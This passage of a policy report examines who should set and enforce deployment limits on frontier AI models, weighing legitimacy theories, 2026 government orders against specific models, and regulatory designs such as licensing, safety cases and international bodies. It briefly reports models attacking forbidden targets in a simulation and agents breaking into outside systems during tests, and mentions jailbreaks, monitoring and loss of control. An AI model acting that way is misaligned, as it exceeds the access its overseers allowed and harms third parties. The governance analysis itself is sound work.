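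Courts can help people who have already suffered harm. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced the decision, though public concern about teenagers' use of chatbots was also growing. Tom's Hardware reported that the Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Altman over the use of the company's technology in connection with a shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

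Lawsuits and foreign regulators have changed products already on the market, mostly over harms that people could see and trace to a company. There is no clear public example of an election, hearing, consultation or lawsuit stopping the release of a frontier model because of a possible catastrophe.

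## What would make this division of decisions legitimate?

A decision about a frontier model is legitimate if the people it puts at risk have good reason to accept it, even those who would have decided differently. Most of the decisions made in 2026 don't meet that standard. Companies know their models best but answer mainly to their boards and investors. The US government answers to voters, but it acted mostly through private letters and requests and gave few reasons for them.

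### Authority, expertise and legitimacy

Someone can have the legal authority to set a deployment limit without the expertise to set it well, or vice versa. OpenAI had the authority to release GPT-6 Astra because no US law required it to get permission. Britain's AISI had the expertise to discover that Astra attacked forbidden targets in a simulation, but it could not delay the release. A panel of randomly chosen citizens might have a better claim than either to decide how much danger the public should bear, although it would have no legal power and little technical knowledge.

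In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) says legitimacy rests on arguments that give people a moral duty to obey binding decisions, even ones they dislike. He was writing about governments, which can force people to obey. An AI company can't do that, but it can expose people to a danger they can't refuse, so it owes them a similar justification.

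Scharpf draws two kinds of argument for legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people". A decision can be legitimate because it comes from the people it affects, usually through elections, or because it solves their problems and serves their common interest. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds fair procedure, which means that decision-makers work competently, explain themselves, are accountable to someone and listen to outsiders.

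Good results and participation can each partly make up for weakness in the other. But Schmidt argues that the public is unlikely to forgive a bad result just because officials followed a good procedure, while a biased or incompetent procedure can discredit even a good result.

Results are also a poor guide to whether a decision was acceptable when the danger is a rare catastrophe. The hypothetical model in the first section added 1 chance in 2,000 a year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. A company that released it would have a 99.5% chance of going ten years without causing that attack, and its record would then look perfect. So anyone judging the decision has to look at how the company made it.

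### When may some people put others at risk?

Risk analysts usually add up the benefits and the expected harm, and accept a risk if the benefits are larger. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks they should also consider who gets the benefits and who gets hurt.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only qualified repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send the repairman and 10 if they release the gas, so minimising expected deaths would mean sending him. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

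Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people, and then asks what can override it. Something must, because every driver slightly endangers everyone else in town. Individual consent won't work as the condition, since each person could veto everybody else's car and heating. He tries a series of rules instead, and repairs each one when it fails:

1. A risk is acceptable if it brings a greater benefit to anyone. This allows a company to endanger one person for another's profit.
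2. The benefit must go to the person at risk. This forbids almost all driving, and most technology.
3. People may also expose one another to the same risk if each of them gains from the arrangement. This allows driving, but not an exchange of different risks, as when two towns each put up with a factory whose product the other town uses.
4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This allows the exchange between the towns. It also allows a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and gains almost nothing.
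5. The system must be equitable as well, so that the exposed person gets a fair share of the advantages.

Hansson offers the last rule as a preliminary answer. A patient at a small rural hospital may never have used a chatbot, yet criminals with a frontier model might shut down the hospital's computers during her operation. If everyone's benefits and risks are added together, as is usual, the time that millions of programmers save could justify the risk to her. Under Hansson's rule, that benefit alone wouldn't be enough. The developer would also have to show that she gains from the system, perhaps because the hospital got help to repair its software before the criminals got the model. Early access for defenders is a technical precaution, but it may also be the main thing that people like her get in return for bearing the risk.

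It also matters whether the person exposed to a risk had a say in it. Hansson points out that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, and that consent and responsibility matter as well as probabilities. A security firm that tests a hacking model on its own network has taken a risk, whereas Hugging Face had one imposed on it when OpenAI's agents broke in. Nobody can get consent from everyone a frontier model might harm, so in practice someone needs to speak for the people exposed.

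The weakness of Hansson's rule is that he does not say how large an "equitable" share is, and the hospital patient and the programmer would probably disagree about it. Somebody has to settle that disagreement, so the procedure matters again.

### Five tests

These theories suggest five questions about any decision to set, loosen or overrule a deployment limit.

- **Does anyone represent the people at risk?** They may have elected the decision-maker, or have a representative whom the decision-maker must hear.
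- **Is the decision-maker free of conflicts?** Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit and those who decide, and looks for troubling combinations of these roles. The obvious one here is a person who decides and benefits while others bear the danger.
- **Does the decision-maker publish reasons?** Without them, nobody can tell a careful judgement from a convenient one.
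- **Is there an appeal?** Schmidt notes that openness alone does not make anyone accountable. Some particular body also has to be able to examine the decision.
- **Do similar cases get similar treatment?** If they don't, a limit can become a favour to one company or a punishment for another.

A decision could pass all five tests and still turn out terribly, because the tests cover only participation and procedure. Someone also has to check whether the risk limits work.

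The table applies them to five decisions from 2026. Some of the verdicts are debatable, and the reasons for them follow.

| Decision | Represents those at risk? | Free of conflicts? | Published reasons? | Appeal? | Similar treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | No | Partly | Mostly | None for outsiders | Hard to tell |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | No | No | Mostly | None for outsiders | Hard to tell |
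| Commerce restricts Fable 5 | US voters only | In doubt | No | Yes, but slow | In doubt |
| White House limits GPT-5.6 | US voters only | In doubt | No | No | Partly |
| Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk | US voters only | No | Partly, in court | Yes, but slow | Disputed |

### Should the companies decide because they know most?

The best argument for company discretion is that developers know the most about their models and can act fastest. Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's jailbreak in less than three weeks. OpenAI expects its staff to pause suspicious activity by its models within about an hour if they can't rule out a serious problem. A ministry would take much longer just to learn the facts, most of which are on the company's computers.

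This is a good argument for letting companies run tests and design safeguards. But engineers who know how likely an attack is have no special expertise in whether a hospital patient should have to live with that chance. They can also be wrong about the chance itself. Hansson observes that for people outside a field, the possibility that the experts have made a mistake can be a dominant part of the risk. METR's trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that this is a reasonable worry about AI.

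Companies now both tighten and loosen their own limits, but the argument from speed supports only the tightening. A company that discovers a dangerous jailbreak should be able to tighten its limits at once, without asking anybody. Loosening a limit is rarely so urgent. Delay does hurt defenders, who need good models too, but the company can serve many of them through trusted access while somebody else reviews the wider release.

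Companies do worst on representation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 0% for how it set its risk tolerance, after finding no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require it to ask.

Conflicts of interest are nearly as serious, though Anthropic has done more about them than OpenAI. Both companies' chief executives have to raise money as well as decide on releases, but Anthropic's independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review and has a role in approving the reviewer. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) also describes a rule in version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy under which the board or the Trust had to approve a risk report that relied heavily on marginal risk. The extra check is sensible because a company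 can use its rivals' behaviour to excuse its own risk-taking. However, Anthropic still pays for this system of oversight and can rewrite it.

Both companies do best on publishing reasons. According to Samadi, the same version of Anthropic's policy called for a public risk report every three to six months, with a judgement of whether the benefits outweigh the risks. OpenAI's framework provides for publishing the scope of its tests and its reasons for a release. These documents let outsiders find faults, as they did with GPT-6.2 Astra, but don't give them anywhere to take a complaint. They also don't show whether OpenAI held GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard as the version it had withheld.

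### Should the government decide because voters chose it?

There is a strong argument for letting governments decide how much risk is tolerable. Voters can remove a government but not the chief executive of OpenAI. A government can also count harms that no company would pay for, and apply one rule to every developer. Anthropic accepted much of this argument even while Fable 5 was offline.

The reply is that an election gives officials the powers set out in law but doesn't make every use of those powers fair. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told Gold that the government may properly recall a dangerous model but must do so openly and fairly. He called the government's handling of Fable 5 "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

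The lack of reasons is the clearest failure. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Fortune (2026) reported that when the government lifted the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had been working to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could not tell from this how to avoid the same treatment. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation about its motives by publishing what the threat was, how a company could remove it and whether other models were likely to share it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought it a bad sign for the rule of law that so few facts were known.

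Without stated reasons, the order was also hard to appeal. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick when the government had first raised its concerns, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade Commerce to lift the order, and who would decide. A company needs to know most of this before it can contest an order. OpenAI was in a worse position with GPT-5.6, because the White House denied having made a decision that anyone could appeal.

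The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic got much closer scrutiny, though the Pentagon did not seek it. Lawfare pointed out that one of the laws involved does not require the government to notify the supplier or let it respond, and that it bars court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision. Two courts reviewed the designation anyway, but their rulings came nearly six and seven months after it, a long wait for a supplier that is losing customers.

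That case is also the clearest conflict of interest on the government's side. The Pentagon was a customer in a contract dispute, and it used a security power against the other party. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes a wider problem: the US government wants unrestricted use of AI for itself, including in war, while restricting other countries' access to the best models.

It is less clear whether the quarrel affected the order against Fable 5. The Decoder considered it a likely factor, but thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, took the request to OpenAI as a sign that officials were not mainly trying to cripple Anthropic. That inference is reasonable but limited, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own. Either the timing or the quarrel might explain the difference in treatment, and the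 government has published nothing that would settle the question.

Representative Gregory Meeks complained at a July hearing that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone, according to S&P Global. Jeffrey Kessler, the export control chief, answered a related criticism by saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point about emergencies, since a general rule takes months to write and a dangerous model may cause harm before then. But an emergency order is much easier to defend if the government later explains it and turns the explanation into a rule, and Commerce lifted its order without doing either.

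### Does security require secrecy?

Officials can't always publish their reasons. If Commerce had described Amazon's jailbreak in full on 12 June, it would have given attackers the technique. A developer that knew the exact questions in a classified hacking test could also train its model to do badly on them.

But these are reasons to hide particular details, and the government hid much more. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that under older export controls, the government for decades published the encryption strength or computer performance that triggered the controls but kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes doing the same for AI, by publishing the abilities that trigger a review and keeping the tests secret. National security doesn't obviously require officials to hide who makes the decision or how long a review can last. Yet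 Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the White House framework covered.

Sometimes publishing even the general reason would be dangerous, for instance if a model had found an unrepaired flaw in the power grid. The government could then explain its decision privately to a judge or to members of Congress, and publish the reason after the repair. The four members who wrote to Lutnick had offered to meet in a classified session. Companies can also share dangerous details privately and publish them later, but they have a weaker case for hiding trade secrets, because that secrecy mostly protects the company.

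The tests need only one change to meet this objection. The decision-maker has to give full reasons to someone independent who can reject them, and give the public as much of that reasoning as is safe to disclose.

### What if the public chooses badly?

A majority might accept too little risk. People's answers to questions about risk depend on the wording, and a frightening description could lead voters to ban a model that would have prevented more attacks than it caused.

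A majority might also accept too much risk, especially if other people bear it. Suppose the invented model's 5 expected deaths a year all fell among 1 million people who depend on small hospitals and utilities with old software, instead of being spread over all 340 million. Each of those 1 million would face a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, which is 340 times the average and five times the level that Britain's HSE treats as broadly acceptable. The other 339 million could vote for the release without bearing any of this risk.

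Scharpf argues that majority rule is justified only if the majority takes the minority's welfare into account, and that democracies add individual rights and independent courts because majorities often don't. The tests provide some of the same protection. The million people would need their own representative as well as a share of the national vote, and they could appeal on the ground that they get the danger without a fair share of the benefit. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels drawn from several groups, whose members would have time to hear the evidence. Such panels could provide representation without a referendum on each model.

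The objection still has some force, because a well-informed and fairly chosen body can get the answer wrong. But a company can also get it wrong, and the people who suffer as a result had no part in the decision.

### Who represents people in other countries?

Scharpf describes a mismatch between the people who choose a government and the people its decisions affect. His example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for the policy. In *Governing in Europe*, Scharpf (1999) argues that economic and legal integration weakens national governments' ability to solve problems, and with it their democratic legitimacy.

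Frontier AI has the same mismatch on a larger scale. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, but their government and companies decide most of what happens to the strongest closed models. Australians had no vote on the tests during which an OpenAI agent broke into their Medicare portal. The order against Fable 5 would have made the mismatch worse if Anthropic had been able to carry it out as written. Americans could have kept using the model to defend their systems, while a hospital in France would have lost it and could still have been attacked by someone using it through a stolen American account. By Hansson's standard, that hospital's patients would bear a risk without a fair share of the advantages.

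A larger decision-making body would not easily solve this. Scharpf warns that one policy for many countries fits each less well, and that people accept being outvoted only by a group they feel they belong to. No such group includes the whole world.

This objection therefore succeeds against every national government, whichever version of the representation test is used. The other four tests don't depend on citizenship. A government or company can publish its reasons to everyone, hear complaints from abroad and warn foreign victims as quickly as domestic ones. It can also let other governments examine a model early, as AISI often does. Conner lists as an open question whether the White House framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, people in Britain would have no official body able to examine an American model on their behalf before its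 release.

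## What other arrangements have been proposed?

Most of the alternatives would move the final decision about a dangerous model from its developer to a government regulator, government-licensed private regulators, an assessor who judges the developer's proof of safety, or an international body. The table gives the usual form of each design. Most of the proposals don't include a probability of catastrophe above which someone must stop a release, so whoever runs the system would still have to choose one.

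| Design | Who sets the tolerable level? | Who measures? | Who can stop a release? | Who hears an appeal? | How could it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulator | Congress or the regulator | The regulator or licensed testers | The regulator, or a judge at its request | The courts | It is too slow, or relies too much on the companies |
| Licensed private regulators | The government, or each private body | The private regulator | Often nobody, though a developer can lose its certificate | The licensing agency, then the courts | Developers choose the most lenient |
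| Proof of safety | The law, or else the developer | The developer, with an assessor checking | Whoever has to accept the proof | A court or review panel | The assessor accepts a convincing but mistaken argument |
| International agreement | Member governments | National institutes or international inspectors | Each government, on its own territory | Usually nobody above the governments | Important countries stay out or break their promises |

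### A regulator that can block a release

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for a government regulator. They argued that frontier models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the abilities spread quickly. They proposed a process for setting safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and an authority to enforce the standards. It could penalise developers that break them, or require developers to hold a licence to release a model and perhaps even to train one.

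Under licensing, a developer has to wait for the regulator's agreement before releasing a model, whereas a developer facing only a penalty can release it and accept the fine. The paper's many contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every contributor necessarily endorsed every claim. They warned that a regulator could stifle useful technology or fail to keep up with it, and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

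By December 2026 Congress had not passed such a law but had several proposals to consider. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The bill uses California's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Its original text would also stop states from setting their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains. Trahan has been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, so she may not need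 his support.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, would go much further by requiring every AI company to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. Developers of high-risk systems would have to show in government facilities that the systems are safe and get federal approval before release, and inspectors could order a shutdown later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Voters would have more influence than under any other proposal here, but a company that had offended the majority party might struggle to renew its charter.

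*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) deals most directly with the choice of thresholds. It proposes that federal agencies publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with the safeguards each level requires, much as the Energy Department classifies nuclear facilities. Examiners would work inside the companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups made a similar demand in a letter asking senators to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards (ARI 2026).

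### What Anthropic wants from Congress

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A federal agency or licensed private bodies would test the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline.

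The bill that Anthropic circulated in October was narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. The model would have to pose a "foreseeable, imminent" risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

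Involving a judge would give the developer a hearing before a shutdown, which Anthropic did not get in June. But the word "imminent" could make the power very hard to use. The invented model in the first section adds a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of an attack that would kill 200 times as many people as the bill's threshold. A judge could reasonably find that this risk was not imminent, and the model could then go on sale even though it fails HSE's disaster criterion. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

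Amodei's own demands were already growing. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed evaluators inside companies, joint action by governments and industry to control the pace of AI, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
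2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
5. **Pacing.** The government could block a model that passes a capability threshold if the developer's safeguards have not improved to match.

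The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without human involvement. Suppose a company produces a new generation every 120 days and needs each one to build the next. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days, cutting three generations a year to fewer than two. If automation had shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would cut twelve generations a year to three. The rule would therefore slow the fastest automation most. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

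Anthropic has begun trialling a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposed law would let a qualified agency extend the longer wait. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and behaviour.

Part 2 would also leave more power to the states. The October bill would have overridden some of their laws, but Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that followed the new rules would still be liable for harm, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

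Some critics want a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects even a pause, mainly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first. That is a reason to oppose a pause by American companies alone, but a much weaker reason to oppose one that China also observes.

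### What OpenAI wants

In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a national framework with a stronger CAISI. According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), the most capable models would have to undergo federal evaluations, but regulators would not decide whether a company could deploy them. The chief executive would therefore keep the final decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for giving much more detail on overriding state laws than on the thresholds, the tests or who would run them.

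In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), called on 9 September for mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities. Lehane also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but named no body that could order a company to stop. OpenAI later proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before each new level of capability. This would be stricter if someone other than the developer judged the demonstration.

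### Who benefits from the companies' proposals?

Both companies would benefit from parts of their own plans. Anthropic's October bill would have made it harder for the government to suspend its models. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips for China and stronger measures against distillation, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI's blueprint would spare it from following different rules in each state. In April, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. To qualify for the limit, a developer would have had to publish safety reports and avoid intentional or reckless harm.

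Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, wrote that Amodei's plan would let established companies write rules that only they could afford. He also objected that Amodei, despite saying a great deal about controlling AI, said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. To address worries about start-ups, Lehane would apply the rules only to a handful of well-funded laboratories. This would protect most small firms, but not one about to catch up with the leaders.

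Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the outside evaluators would belong to a movement with close ties to Anthropic. Congress could reduce the risk of such ties by having a public body assign the evaluators. Lawmakers could also limit the companies' influence by writing the clauses on vetoes, testers' pay and liability themselves.

### How well does aircraft approval work?

The safety record of American aviation is a good argument for requiring approval before use. US airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. But the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

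The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of approving the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. Regulators in China and Europe grounded the plane before the FAA did. An AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on company staff, since even METR needed OpenAI's evidence to reach its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol.

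Approval of the 737 MAX took about five years, although it was an update of an existing aircraft. Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American and European systems. Much of that time goes on clinical trials. He complains about this delay in the same essay where he recommends the FAA as a model for AI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart, so a reviewer of frontier models would have to finish in weeks. An AI regulator would also have no record comparable to the millions of flights that aviation regulators learn from.

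### Private regulators with a government licence

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer could choose one to certify that the developer took more care than the law normally requires. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

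The private body would examine the whole company, including models that only the company's staff use. Ball prefers this to rules for individual models, because developers update models almost weekly and today's frontier models soon become ordinary. But joining would be voluntary, so the body could only refuse or withdraw the certificate, not force a developer to withhold a model.

The obvious objection is that developers would choose lenient regulators. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $20 million a year to a developer. A strict regulator requires safeguards that cost $50 million, and a lenient one requires safeguards that cost $5 million. The developer would gain $15 million by choosing the lenient regulator and lose $30 million by choosing the strict one. If the government closed the lenient regulator, the developer would therefore do better to leave the scheme.

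Ball's plan includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. One way to discourage it would be to cancel the legal protection of every developer that a careless regulator had certified. Another would be to make membership compulsory, as in an earlier proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic. In their version, private regulators compete over how to achieve the outcomes the government requires, so the public would have some say in how much risk is tolerable.

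Under Ball's plan, people harmed by a misused model would still lose one way to get compensation. If a customer used a certified developer's model in a cyberattack on a hospital, an injured patient would have no claim against the developer, even if the private regulator had done its job badly. California removed a similar protection for developers from SB 813 before it became law.

### Auditors and the clients who pay them

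Financial auditing shows how hard it is for a private inspector to stay independent. Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron collapsed the following year.

Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect private auditors, but after two decades of inspections the auditors were still not reliably thorough. The board reported that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because the board tends to inspect riskier ones.

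Anthropic's October bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. A fixed fee helps, but an evaluator may still soften a report to keep the client.

A government could randomly assign evaluators to AI developers, pay the evaluators from a common fund and recheck some of their results, though it might have only a few qualified groups to choose from. Economists tested this arrangement with pollution auditors at some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In results published in 2013, the randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

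### Making the developer prove safety

Another approach is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Before training or releasing a model, it would have to present a safety case, which breaks a claim that the model is safe enough into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For a model with strong hacking abilities, the argument might have four steps:

1. The tests have revealed nearly everything the model can do.
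2. The safeguards block almost all dangerous requests.
3. Monitoring catches the remaining requests before anyone does serious damage.
4. Attackers can't steal the model and remove its safeguards.

If any step looks weak, the assessor can ask for more evidence or a narrower release. Unclear test results would then matter much more. METR could not settle on an estimate of Sol's abilities, and OpenAI was free to release the model anyway. Under a strict burden of proof, OpenAI would have had to resolve that uncertainty or show why it didn't matter.

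In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer can make in a safety case: that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even without those controls, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The argument from inability is usually the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models become more capable. OpenAI, for example, can no longer make it about Astra's hacking abilities.

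Even a good argument may fall far short of proof. Suppose an assessor is 98% sure of each of the four steps above, and errors in the steps are independent. The chance that all four are correct is then about 92%. This doesn't imply an 8% chance of disaster, because a mistaken step may cause no harm. But the assessor can't claim to have shown that the risk is below, say, 1 in 5,000 a year. A case for training a model is even harder to make, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. It has to be based on forecasts, earlier models and the security of the developer's systems.

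Someone also has to judge the argument, usually with less knowledge than the developer has. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes independent audits of companies' risk reports but asks who would decide what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough. He doubts that lawmakers could specify a report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

A safety case can leave out serious hazards. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and outside advisers were supposed to check it. An official review found in 2009 that the case had missed serious fire hazards, and that many of those involved had treated it as paperwork because they assumed the plane was safe. An AI company that has released several models without a disaster could easily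 make the same mistake.

A safety case therefore works only as well as the body that judges it. If company employees judge it, as in OpenAI's current system, the safety case is a more careful form of self-regulation. A government regulator could use it to block releases, but would need enough expertise to find errors in the developer's argument.

### An international threshold

American regulators cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open-weight model, and Australian regulators could not have stopped OpenAI's tests in the United States. An international agreement could address both problems if the relevant countries joined and complied.

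Governments came closest to setting common thresholds at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when they agreed to define them by the Paris summit, but they missed that deadline. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, separately agreed at Seoul to say at what point severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

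Most of the leading companies published safety frameworks, which is more than the governments did, but the promise the companies made at Seoul let each choose its own thresholds and included no penalties. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to pause in cases where it lacks a significant lead, which seems hard to reconcile with what it agreed to at Seoul.

Some proposals would create a more powerful authority. In 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Such a body would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

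The IAEA's history shows the limits of inspection. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Those members include the United States and China, which have the leading AI developers.

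In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed using trade to make countries enforce minimum AI standards. An international organisation would check whether each country did so, without inspecting every company itself. Member countries would refuse to buy products that used AI from countries that failed the check, and could refuse to sell those countries chips for building AI. A small country would have a strong reason to comply, but the threat would be much weaker against the United States or China, since few countries could afford to stop trading with either.

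Both OpenAI and Anthropic now favour some international coordination. OpenAI's Lehane wants countries to agree on how to measure capabilities and when development should slow or stop. Anthropic's Amodei wants to work with China on safety while denying it advanced chips, and has welcomed the new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents. The chip controls might give China a reason to bargain, but they might also convince it that American talk of safety is a way to keep it behind. The hotline can help each government respond to an accident, but it does not commit either to a limit on risk.
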